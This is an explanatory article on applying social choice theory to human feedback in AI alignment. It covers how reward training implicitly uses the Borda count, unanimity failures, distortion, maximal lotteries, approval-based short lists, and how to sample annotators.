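# Reducing human feedback to a short list of acceptable AI behaviours

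## The task, the terms and a small ballot

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely on people's judgements to decide how a model should behave. Some people compare the model's answers, and others vote on rules for it to follow. They often disagree, and no model can satisfy them all. Reducing human feedback to a short list means applying a procedure to their reported judgements to choose a few acceptable behaviours from the many a model could show.

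The general problem is much older than language models. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences become collective decisions, addresses it in a branch called multi-winner voting, where voters' preferences determine a committee of fixed size. In *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, Lackner and Skowron (2020) list uses outside parliaments, including selecting search results, recommending films and siting public facilities. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue for applying social choice theory to AI.

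In that application the voters are annotators, the people whose judgements of model behaviour a developer collects. There are usually far fewer annotators than stakeholders, the term that *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) uses for everyone a system affects, including the general public. The candidates are the behaviours that could go on the list. The literature also calls the list a slate, a committee or a shortlist. Throughout, n is the number of annotators, m is the number of candidates and k is the length of the list.

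### Training on comparisons and training on principles

A pretrained language model has learned from internet text and, without further training, may produce repetitive or harmful output. AI companies mainly correct this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. An annotator sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a function r that gives each answer a score, on the assumption that an annotator prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′)))). Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language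 model's policy, the rule by which it produces answers with some randomness, so that high-scoring answers become more frequent. A penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one, but if the penalty is weak, even a small difference in score can change the model's behaviour a lot. The scores must also generalise from the prompts and answers that annotators saw to ones they didn't, and from the annotators to a much wider population of users.

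Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, starts instead from a constitution, a set of principles that people write and a language model applies. As Conitzer and colleagues describe it, the model answers a prompt, the training procedure draws a principle from the constitution, and the model revises its answer to fit. After several rounds, the prompt and the last revision become training data. A separate model then reads a prompt, some of the principles and a pair of answers, and the probabilities it assigns to the two answers become training data for a reward model. The rest of the training resembles RLHF. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, trace the method to an earlier practice at Anthropic, in which human annotators judged answers against the stated principles of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

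*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes the political argument that the public can read and debate a written constitution far more easily than the scattered choices of crowdworkers. That argument doesn't require the constitution to be a short list. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reported in January that the company was moving away from training Claude on a simple list. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the values the company hopes the model will have, by analogy with a person who has good values and is also very good at a job. A list of separate principles therefore describes much current research better than it describes current practice at Anthropic, which introduced the method.

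### Why a developer might want several behaviours

Annotators disagree a good deal even on ordinary training data. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that, for older models, agreement was 76% among OpenAI's annotators, who had been screened for agreeing with one another, and 63% among Anthropic's. Two people picking at random between two answers would agree half the time. These figures don't separate carelessness from real differences of view. The standard training approach doesn't either, since according to Halpern and colleagues it treats conflicting judgements as noisy readings of one shared truth. This has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree, but it is much harder to defend for a moral question on which people hold settled and opposed views.

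If the disagreement is real, any single answer to a controversial question will leave out considerations that matter to one side. Training can make the omission worse. Under strong optimisation, the policy concentrates on a few high-scoring answers and amplifies majority views, which Halpern and colleagues call preference collapse. At the other extreme, a developer could let the model answer at random, in proportions that reflect people's preferences. Conitzer and colleagues place multi-winner voting between these extremes. It yields a small, fixed number of answers, which the system can present together as bullet points.

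A list postpones part of the decision, since someone still has to decide what the model does when three answers are acceptable and the user wants one. For questions of plain fact, or tasks on which nearly everyone agrees, the extra procedure may help very little.

### Lists of answers, of principles and of models

*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces a separate list of answers for each prompt, such as whether a country should have mandatory military service. The system holds language-model simulations of, say, 1,000 individuals and selects about 10 of them to query for each prompt. A model then merges the 10 responses into one reply, though the paper covers only the selection and leaves the merging to later work. The selection aims to be proportional, so a group that makes up one tenth of the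 pool and shares a high opinion of some response should get one of the 10 places, and a group twice as large should get two.

Principles, by contrast, apply across prompts. Anthropic (2023) asked about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each, which the company used to produce a constitution of 75 principles. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) explain in *Collective Constitutional AI* that they also merged duplicate ideas and reworded the rest, because people had written statements such as "The AI should not do X" while the training needed instructions for choosing between two responses. Bachmann and colleagues object that the process offers no formal guarantees, and propose treating the choice of a constitution as a multi-winner election with values as the candidates.

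Principles can also be obtained without asking anyone to write or vote on them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) starts from a dataset of pairwise comparisons and searches for a short set of principles that would lead a language model to make the same choices. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes a procedure that selects principles one at a time, up to a cap of, for example, 30. Each step adds the principle that most increases the share of human choices reproduced by a majority vote among the selected principles. (Here, as elsewhere in the literature, the principles are the voters; in what follows, people vote and principles are candidates.) The paper also lists principles chosen by a simpler measure, the number of human choices a principle gets right minus the number it gets wrong. One of them tells the model to select the more descriptive and elaborate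 response. Annotators may well have chosen that way, but a list inferred from their behaviour can't show whether they would endorse it as a rule.

The items on a list can also be whole models, or the reward functions used to train them. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) studies how to compress annotators' rankings of answers into a small set of reward functions, each with its own ordering, while preserving the diversity of the original rankings. A company might then let each user pick the model that suits them, or draw one of the models at random for each reply. Conitzer and colleagues compare having several models to diners splitting up when they cannot agree on a restaurant. They add that splitting may divide people needlessly, that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that AI systems with different goals, unlike restaurants, may come into conflict.

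### The ballot

We use a small invented example to compare methods on the same numbers. A user asks an assistant whether assisted dying is right. The developer has five candidate answers (m = 5), wants a list of three (k = 3), and asks 12 annotators (n = 12) which answers they find acceptable.

| Candidate | What the assistant does | Annotators who approve |
|---|---|---|
| A | Gives a balanced overview, first version | 6 |
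| B | Gives a balanced overview, second version | 6 |
| C | Gives a balanced overview, third version | 6 |
| D | Declines and points to sources | 4 |
| E | Gives an opinion with reasons | 2 |

Six annotators each approve A, B and C only. Four approve only D, and two approve only E. The quota is the number of annotators divided by the number of places on the list, n/k = 4. A group needs at least that many members to claim one place, so D has exactly enough supporters and E has too few.

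A developer who samples candidate answers from a model should expect near-duplicates like A, B and C, which differ only on the surface. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model tends to produce the same substantive answer in many wordings. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that models asked to answer questions without a consensus gave balanced and varied responses, so many of the candidates for such questions are likely to be balanced overviews.

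Each annotator here has filled in an approval ballot, the set of candidates that he or she marks as acceptable. Lackner and Skowron recommend the format because it takes much less effort than a full ranking and has a clear meaning, but they acknowledge that it leaves out information. An annotator cannot report that B adds nothing once A is on the list. A missing mark is also ambiguous. The ballot does not show whether the ten annotators who did not approve E are indifferent to a model that gives its opinion on assisted dying, or whether some of them think it should never do so.

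### Two readings of "acceptable"

An acceptable list can mean one that includes something each sizable group accepts. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014) introduced a precise version of this idea in social choice theory. With n annotators and k places, a list provides justified representation if, in every group of at least n/k annotators who all approve the same candidate, at least one member approves something on the list. The reasoning is that each group of n/k voters deserves one of the k places. With 12 annotators and three places, n/k is four, so any list without D fails because D's four supporters would approve nothing on it. A list without an overview would also fail, but every list of three includes one because only D and E are not overviews. Six of the ten possible lists pass. They contain D and any two of the other four candidates, so E may be included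 or left out.

The phrase can also mean that most people accept every item on the list. If "most" means more than half of the 12 people, each item needs at least seven approvals, and no candidate has that many. If exactly half is enough, A, B and C qualify but D and E do not. The only possible list of three is then the three overviews, which includes nothing that D's supporters approved. With these numbers, no list satisfies both readings.

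Lackner and Skowron give a closely parallel example with 100 voters, of whom 66 approve a, b and c, 33 approve d, and one approves e. They consider three possible committees of three: a, b and c, the candidates with the most support; a, d and e, which includes someone each voter approves; and a, b and d, which gives the 66 voters, about two thirds of the total, two of the three seats. They call all three committees sensible and find it easy to argue for or against each.

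For AI behaviour, the answer may depend partly on how the assistant uses the list. If it merges all the items into one reply, each user sees the whole list, and it seems natural to ask whether readers from any large group will find a view there that they accept. If it shows one item at a time, a user may see only an item they find unacceptable, so wide acceptance of each item matters more. Neither consideration is decisive. A group of four people out of 12 may reasonably object to a reply that never includes what they asked for, and the other eight may just as reasonably object to an assistant that declines to answer.

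### The steps in order

Conitzer and colleagues ask four questions about training a model on human feedback: which people judge the outputs, what criteria they use, how the developer combines their judgements, and how those judgements relate to what people prefer. For a short list, these questions expand into six steps.

1. Choose the annotators. If two of the six who approve the overviews had made way for two more people who approve only E, E's supporters would have reached the quota.
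2. Choose the candidates, and what to ask about them. Annotators might approve, compare, rank or rate, and in some methods the candidates do not exist until a model writes them.
3. Choose the voting rule that turns the ballots into k items. RLHF also combines judgements, but without an explicit choice of rule.
4. Decide what to do about a behaviour that one group wants and another rejects, which requires asking about rejection as well as approval.
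5. Work out what annotators could gain by misreporting, that is, by giving feedback that differs from their real view in order to change the result.
6. Put the list into the model, whether by training on it, by merging its items into one reply, or by running several models side by side.

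## How standard training already settles disagreement

A developer who trains one reward model on many people's comparisons adopts a voting rule, usually without choosing it. The model gives each answer a single score, so when annotators disagree, training has to favour some comparisons over others. Under idealised conditions, the model ranks the answers in the same order as the Borda count, an election method.

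### From the training loss to the Borda score

The formula by which RLHF links scores to annotators' choices is called the Bradley–Terry model. When an annotator prefers answer y to answer y′, the training procedure adds this amount to a total called the loss:

log(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

The loss for each comparison is close to zero if the reward model r already scores the preferred response y far above the other, and 0.69 if the two scores are equal. If the model ranks them in the wrong order, the loss grows almost in proportion to the gap between the scores. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the total loss.

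To find the voting rule inside this procedure, Halpern and colleagues suppose that the developer knows P(y ≻ y′), the share of annotators who prefer y to y′, for every pair of candidate answers to one prompt. They also let each answer have any score at all. Writing σ(t) for 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), the average loss over randomly drawn pairs is

L(r) = −E[ P(y ≻ y′) · log σ(r(y) − r(y′)) ]

The proof then takes three steps.

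1. At the minimum, a slight change to one answer's score cannot lower the loss. The derivative of L with respect to r(y) is proportional to the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z) over randomly drawn rivals z, so this average must be zero.
2. It follows that the average of P(y ≻ z) equals the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)). The first of these is the Borda score of y, that is, how often annotators prefer y to a randomly drawn rival.
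3. The average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) depends on y only through r(y), and it rises whenever r(y) rises. An answer with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher reward, and the reverse.

The result holds even if annotators don't behave as the Bradley–Terry model says they do. The fitted scores still reproduce each answer's average success against its rivals, though they may be wrong about particular contests. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the second step to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. The result also applies outside training. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fit a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes between chatbots, in effect rank the chatbots by Borda score.

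### Twenty-three annotators and three possible winners

A small example from Conitzer and colleagues shows how much the result depends on the rule. Twenty-three annotators rank three answers, A, B and C, which are unrelated to the answers on the assisted-dying ballot.

| Number of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
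| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second place. C gets 25 points, B gets 24 and A gets 20, so C wins. Instant runoff removes the answer with the fewest first places, which is C with six. Of the six annotators who ranked C first, four ranked A second and two ranked B second, so A then beats B by 12 to 11.

Ranked pairs uses head-to-head majorities. Here A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. The method drops the narrowest majority, A's over B, which leaves B first, C second and A last.

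Each answer wins under one of these well-known rules. Conitzer and colleagues cite Arrow's impossibility theorem, which explains why no rule can settle the matter by meeting every reasonable demand. Suppose a rule turns any set of rankings of three or more candidates into one collective ranking. If the collective ranking always matches unanimous preferences, and its order of each pair depends only on how people order that pair, then a single person's ranking always determines the collective one.

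Standard reward training gives the highest reward to the Borda winner. Solving the equations above for this example gives C a reward about 0.06 higher than B's and 0.29 higher than A's. The fitted model therefore predicts about a 51% chance that a random annotator prefers C to B, but only 10 of the 23 annotators (43%) do.

Reinforcement learning can turn that slight lead into a model that gives C almost every time. In the ideal case, the new policy multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(λr), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to one. A weaker penalty for leaving the old policy means a larger λ. If the three answers start out equally likely, λ = 10 produces C 62% of the time, B 35% and A 3%. At λ = 100, the model gives C in 99.7% of replies, although a majority of annotators prefer B.

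C wins because few people dislike it. It has the fewest first places, but only four annotators put it last, against eight for B and 11 for A. Halpern and colleagues say Borda favours broadly acceptable answers, and report the classic complaint that it therefore rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. This may suit a developer who wants behaviour that most people can live with. But near-duplicates among the candidates can change the scores, and two of B's nine supporters could make B win by falsely ranking C last.

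### Majority labels

If several annotators have judged the same pair of answers, the developer can keep only the majority's choice as the training label. Halpern and colleagues find this practice in many prominent systems. A reward model trained on these labels follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in head-to-head majority votes.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the difference matters. Two of five people rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins the Borda count with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, even though three of the five put blue first. Without green, blue wins, though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. The Copeland rule chooses blue with or without green.

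When the majority decides each label, a vote of 12 to 11 produces the same label as a vote of 23 to none, so the training data no longer show that 11 people disagreed. In the 23-annotator example, the labels don't even determine a best answer. Each of the three answers beats one rival and loses to the other, so they tie, and the model's behaviour depends on the old policy and on chance details of training.

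### How a reward model can overrule every annotator

Borda and Copeland both respect unanimity, meaning that if everybody prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer ranks higher. A reward model that computes all its scores from shared parameters may not. Sharing parameters lets it score answers that no annotator has judged, but also means that changing one score changes others.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest kind of reward model, in which numerical features describe each answer and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. It proves that, for a wide family of losses including Bradley–Terry, the trained model can give answer B a higher reward than answer A even though every annotator prefers A. This can happen even if the developer has every annotator's complete ranking.

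*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* explains the cause with a single annotator and three answers. In an illustrative version, the answers have features X = (1, 0), Y = (0, 0) and Z = (−0.1, 0.1), and the annotator weights the features 0.5 and 1. The annotator's scores are then 0.5 for X, 0.05 for Z and 0 for Y. When a reward model is fitted to the three comparisons between these answers, with the length of its weight vector fixed at one, the best weights are about 1.00 and 0.06. These give X a score of 1.00, Y a score of 0 and Z a score of −0.09, so the model ranks Z below Y even though the only annotator preferred Z.

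Weights that misorder Y and Z can give a lower total loss because the two answers have nearly the same features. With weights of this size, comparing Y and Z adds roughly 0.7 to the loss whichever one the model ranks higher. X is far from both, and weighting the first feature heavily widens X's lead over each of them. The weights that produce the wrong order give a total loss of 1.34, compared with 1.68 for weights in the annotator's own proportions, scaled to length one.

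Ordinary training need not fix the length of the weights, but disagreement between annotators has a similar effect. If some annotators prefer one answer and others prefer another, the loss penalises a wide gap between the two scores in either direction, which keeps the weights small. Ge and colleagues construct an example in which two groups rank three answers in opposite orders, and each answer also has a slightly altered copy. Everyone agrees on the order of one answer and its copy, but the disputed comparisons dominate the fit and the model reverses that pair.

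A more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem. *Enforcing Axioms* proves that it persists for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on their parameters. Three annotators are enough for the polynomial result, but the number of answers in that construction grows with the degree d as d(d + 1) + 2, from eight answers for degree two to 112 for degree ten.

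Majority labels do not help either. Ge and colleagues show that any rule that uses only majority results, and must rank answers by a weighted sum of features, can violate unanimity by ranking an answer above one that everybody prefers to it. Their remedy abandons loss minimisation. It fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each place the answer with the most majority wins among those that a weighted sum could put there, and it never violates unanimity. *Enforcing Axioms* keeps the loss and changes the data instead. For weighted-sum rewards, and under some further assumptions, unanimity holds if the comparisons point evenly in all directions of the feature space and the two answers in every pair are the same distance apart.

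These proofs show that a bad dataset exists, but give little indication of how often real preference data contain one. Hundreds of annotators will seldom all agree on anything contested, so a literal violation may be rare in ordinary RLHF. Violations are a more serious worry when the voters are a few principles. For example, a model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless should not give a higher reward to an answer that is worse on all three.

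### The cost of not knowing how much people care

Even without these errors, comparisons leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose 60 of 100 people value answer X at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and answer Y at 0, while the other 40 value X at 0 and Y at 1. Average satisfaction is 0.06 with X and 0.4 with Y, but X wins 60 to 40 if everyone always picks the answer they like more.

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss with a quantity called distortion, which they adapt from social choice theory. Each person i has a utility between zero and one for each answer, and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(β(uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(y′))). A higher β means choices follow utilities more reliably. Someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 88% of the time when β = 2, and more than 99% of the time when β = 5. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided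 by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations and with unlimited data.

| Method | Free choice of policy | Policy must stay close to the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward training | at least about β, at most of order β² | at least exponential in β, and in some cases without any bound |
| Nash learning (explained below) | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |

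The approximations hold for large β. The exact lower limit is (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)), which is 1.31 for β = 2, 2.53 for β = 5 and 5.00 for β = 10. So at β = 10, every method has some population for which it achieves at most a fifth of the highest possible average utility.

More reliable annotators make the worst case worse because a weak preference can be detected only when people choose inconsistently. In the example of the 60 and the 40, at β = 10 the 60 people with a slight preference would choose X only 73% of the time, while the 40 would almost always choose Y. X would then win only 44% of the comparisons, so Y would come out ahead.

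The unbounded case for reward training arises when the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, so the choice of what annotators compare affects the result. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same distortion as standard RLHF in this analysis. These figures are worst cases under an assumed model of choice, and a typical population may lose much less. They still show that the rule matters even to a developer who cares only about average satisfaction, and that a rule that works with probabilities does better on this measure.

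### Choosing a lottery over answers

When majority preferences form a cycle, as they do among the 23 annotators, a majority prefers some other answer to any single winner. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the answers. Define the margin M(y, y′) as the number of annotators who prefer y to y′ minus the number who prefer y′ to y. A lottery p is maximal if an answer drawn from p has an average margin of at least zero over an answer drawn from any other lottery q. Checking p against each single answer is enough, because its margin against any mixture is an average of its margins against single answers.

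In the example, M(A, B) = 1, M(B, C) = 3 and M(C, A) = 7, and reversing a pair changes the sign. The maximal lottery gives A probability 3/11, B 7/11 and C 1/11:

| Rival answer | Average margin of the lottery |
|---|---|
| A | (7/11)(−1) + (1/11)(7) = 0 |
| B | (3/11)(1) + (1/11)(−3) = 0 |
| C | (3/11)(−7) + (7/11)(3) = 0 |

No answer beats the lottery on average, so no mixture of answers can either. When three answers beat each other in a circle, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B has a high probability because C beats A by a wide margin. C would have been the model's usual answer under standard training, but under the lottery it appears one time in 11.

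If one answer beats each of the others in a majority vote (a Condorcet winner), the lottery always picks it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues add that maximal lotteries avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem in a certain sense. When the outcomes are lotteries and people's preferences between them meet some technical assumptions, versions of Arrow's conditions become compatible, and only maximal lotteries satisfy them all.

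Nash learning from human feedback applies the idea to training. Two policies answer the same prompt, and a model of human preferences estimates which answer people would prefer. The goal is a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game between them. In practice, the policy competes against versions of itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that, without a penalty for moving away from the old policy, the solution is the maximal lottery. This still holds if people who are indifferent between two answers pick one at random.

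They also compared the two approaches by training copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, to name a favourite colour. Each training set held 2,048 artificial comparisons. They trained one copy with standard RLHF and another with self-play preference optimisation, a Nash-type method.

| Simulated preferences | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rank red, green, blue; 3 rank blue, red, green | red, probability near 1 | blue, probability near 1 |
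| The same five people, without green | blue | blue, probability near 1 |
| 3 people whose rankings form a circle | green, probability 1 | each colour about 33% |

The results match the theory closely, including the reversal that green causes under RLHF. In the circular case nothing favours green, and the authors attribute RLHF's choice to chance in training. The test used only three possible one-word answers and invented annotators, so it confirms the mechanism but doesn't show that people would prefer the resulting model in ordinary use. The advantage also depends on the kind of disagreement. According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), if the population's choices fit a single Bradley–Terry model, both methods reach the same answer when fully optimised.

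Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion for the population's average, but Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, note that this guarantee does not extend to groups within the population. They tested this with people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring the outcome with held-out ratings. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning that the best single lottery for that group would have given it 28% more utility. A version that could give different lotteries to different groups reduced the figure to 1.08, but it requires information about which groups a user belongs to, which a developer may not have or may not want to use.

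### The lottery as a short list

The answers with positive probability in a maximal lottery are a kind of short list. They all belong to the Smith set from voting theory, the smallest group of candidates in which every member beats every candidate outside it by a majority. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that this idea suits language models because no single summary of the French Revolution, for example, is likely to beat every other possible summary, but a group of good ones might beat the rest.

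However, a developer cannot choose the length of this list. With the 23 annotators, it contains all three candidates. With the five people and their colours, it contains only one, and the two who prefer red never get it. A majority by one person would have been enough to produce the same result. In a trained model, the penalty for moving away from the old policy keeps a little probability on every answer that policy could give. The list therefore has no clear end, and the developer would need to pick a cut-off.

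If annotators in the assisted-dying ballot prefer any answer they approve of to any they don't, each of the three balanced overviews beats declining to answer by 6 to 4 and giving an opinion by 6 to 2. The maximal lottery therefore divides all the probability among the overviews. Declining gets none, although the minority of four annotators who approve only of that answer is large enough to claim one of three places under the quota. The Borda score also puts the overviews first, so switching from reward training to Nash learning would not help these four annotators on this ballot.

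Neither method uses information about whether annotators find an answer acceptable. Someone happy with all three answers and someone offended by all three can give the same ranking, so both methods treat them alike. If all 23 annotators thought A, B and C unacceptable, the lottery would still assign them probabilities of 3/11, 7/11 and 1/11. Even on the rankings alone, 11 of the 23 annotators put A last, yet the lottery gives it to more than a quarter of users.

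## Choosing whose feedback counts

Reward training, majority labels and Nash learning all start from a given set of annotators. The developer chooses these annotators, and that can determine which behaviours end up on the list. Who the developer should ask depends on what it wants their judgements for.

### Three roles for an annotator

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to examine. They may supply evidence about facts, such as whether a drug dose is safe, or about a community's views, such as whether its members would find a word offensive. Or they may have authority, so that their decision gives the developer a reason to act because of who they are, whether or not the decision is correct.

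Each role calls for a different sample and different weights.

| Role | Whom to ask | What disagreement means | Whose judgement counts for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Someone has misread the developer's wishes | Those who match the developer best |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Someone is mistaken | The better informed |
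| Evidence about opinion | A cross-section of the community | Opinion is divided, which is part of the finding | Nobody's, except to correct a skewed sample |
| Authority | A random or representative group | A fair procedure has to settle it | Nobody's, unless fairness gives a reason |

Coyne's main example of extension is OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off when hiring annotators. Coyne reads Anthropic's approach in the same year as a search for evidence. Its researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations.

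Having more annotators helps when the question is one of fact. If each annotator has an independent 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. This result, known as Condorcet's jury theorem, depends heavily on the annotators being independent. A hundred people with the same background may all miss the same harm, so Coyne recommends a wide range of annotators for factual questions, even if the mix doesn't match the population.

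Authority is harder to establish. Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone annotator has any, but argues that a random or representative group can, provided the developer consents to be bound by it. One objection is that the developer still sets the question and can ignore the answer. Coyne replies that organisations do give power to bodies and then leave them alone, as governments do with independent agencies. That reply works only if the developer does not interfere. A developer that advertises its annotators' authority but dismisses those who disagree with it still holds the power, while appearing not to be responsible for the decisions.

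The same system may need all three roles. Coyne would leave a chatbot's tone largely to the developer, treat medical dosage as a matter for evidence, and give a representative group authority over political controversies. Assisted dying seems to belong with the controversies, since reasonable people persistently disagree about it and no agreed standard settles it. If so, the 12 annotators on the ballot should resemble the stakeholders, and screening them for agreement would make them less representative. People who know the subject should still judge whether the sources that answer D points to are accurate.

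### Whoever is easy to reach

Most feedback has come from convenience samples, which consist of people the developer can recruit quickly. Conitzer and colleagues list Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI among the places where earlier projects found annotators. Such samples are cheap, and if annotators only apply the developer's judgement to more cases, it hardly matters that they are unlike the public.

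For the other roles it can matter a great deal, and the resulting data may not show the problem. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares several public datasets. One of them, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, contains 169,352 comparisons from only 115 annotators, an average of nearly 1,500 each. It doesn't record which annotator made which choice, so nobody can check whether a few dozen people of one background outvoted the rest.

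People who sign up to judge chatbots are likely to use them too. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports a survey in which regular users had 6.82 times the odds of being enthusiastic about the technology's benefits, and 0.35 times the odds of being concerned about its risks. If 30% of other people were enthusiastic, an odds ratio of 6.82 would mean that about 75% of regular users were. The analysis controlled for age, gender, education and politics, so a developer couldn't expect to remove this skew by balancing the sample on those traits.

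Even a study designed to capture different values can have an uneven sample. Of the 1,095 participants in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), 44% were aged 18 to 30 and another 29% were aged 31 to 40.

### How chance can cost a group its place

Drawing annotators at random from all stakeholders removes this kind of skew. Everyone has the same chance of being chosen, so a group's expected share of the sample equals its share of the population. The actual share may still differ, especially in a small sample.

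Suppose that 40% of stakeholders accept one particular answer and no other, and that the list has three places. The group is larger than a third, so it deserves one of them. In a sample of 12 the quota is four. The number of group members drawn, X, follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of drawing too few is

P(X ≤ 3) = 0.6¹² + 12 · 0.4 · 0.6¹¹ + 66 · 0.4² · 0.6¹⁰ + 220 · 0.4³ · 0.6⁹ ≈ 0.23

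| Annotators | Quota | Expected number from the group | Chance of falling below the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 4.8 | 23% |
| 120 | 40 | 48 | about 6% |
| 1,200 | 400 | 480 | less than one in a million |

With 12 annotators, the group loses its claim in nearly one in four samples, whatever voting rule the developer uses afterwards. A group can also gain a claim by chance. A group with 30% of stakeholders is too small to claim a place, but about half of all samples of 12 contain at least four of its members, which is enough for a claim.

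Stratified sampling deals with this by dividing stakeholders into groups, called strata, and drawing a fixed number at random from each. The group's proportional share is 4.8 of the 12 annotators, so the developer draws five from the group and seven from everyone else. This removes the 23% risk, and even rounding down to four would meet the quota. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) gives the example of a 25-member panel with six people aged 18 to 29, eight aged 30 to 44, seven aged 45 to 64 and four aged 65 or over. Every possible panel with those numbers is equally likely.

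The 40% share an opinion, which the developer doesn't know until it asks, so it can only stratify by traits it knows beforehand, such as age. Suppose 60% of the younger half of stakeholders and 20% of the older half accept the answer, which again makes 40% overall. Drawing six annotators from each half lowers the risk of missing the quota only from 23% to 20%. When traits predict opinions this weakly, asking more people helps far more than choosing the strata well.

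### Quotas, volunteers and citizens' assemblies

A developer rarely has a list of all stakeholders to draw from, and people can refuse to take part. Developers therefore usually use a quota sample, recruiting volunteers until they have the planned number from each category. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) did this for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a website where people take paid studies. They aimed to match samples of at least 300 people in each of the UK and the US to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 further national studies with quotas that gave each world region a similar number of places. Their sample was much broader than an ordinary crowdwork sample, but it still leaned towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it spoke English.

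A panel can also meet its quotas and still leave out a group of people. For example, twelve annotators could meet quotas of six women and six people under 40 without including any women under 40. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) raises this problem for citizens' assemblies. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) explains that setting a quota for every combination of traits soon becomes impossible because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Five traits with four values each make 1,024 combinations.

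Citizens' assemblies choose their members by lot, a method called sortition. This suits the authority role particularly well, because nobody has picked the members for their views. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) notes that much of the theory assumes organisers can sample the population directly and that everyone chosen will take part. In practice some people decline, and organisers use quotas to correct the balance among those who accept. These quotas give volunteers a reason to lie about their background.

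A larger sample doesn't correct for refusals. If members of the 40% group accept an invitation half as often as other people, they make up only 25% of the volunteers (0.2 out of 0.8). A random draw of 1,200 volunteers would contain about 300 of them, short of the quota of 400. Stratified sampling can restore the numbers if the developer can identify the group, but the members who volunteered may still think differently from those who didn't. The first sign of this problem would be response rates that differ between groups, so organisers need to record who declined as well as who took part.

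### Elected and delegated representatives

Stakeholders could instead choose who speaks for them. Conitzer and colleagues suggest electing representatives by a proportional voting method, or letting people delegate their say to someone else, who may delegate it again (liquid democracy). Both methods give representatives a mandate that a randomly chosen annotator lacks, and let people who know little about language models rely on someone who has studied them.

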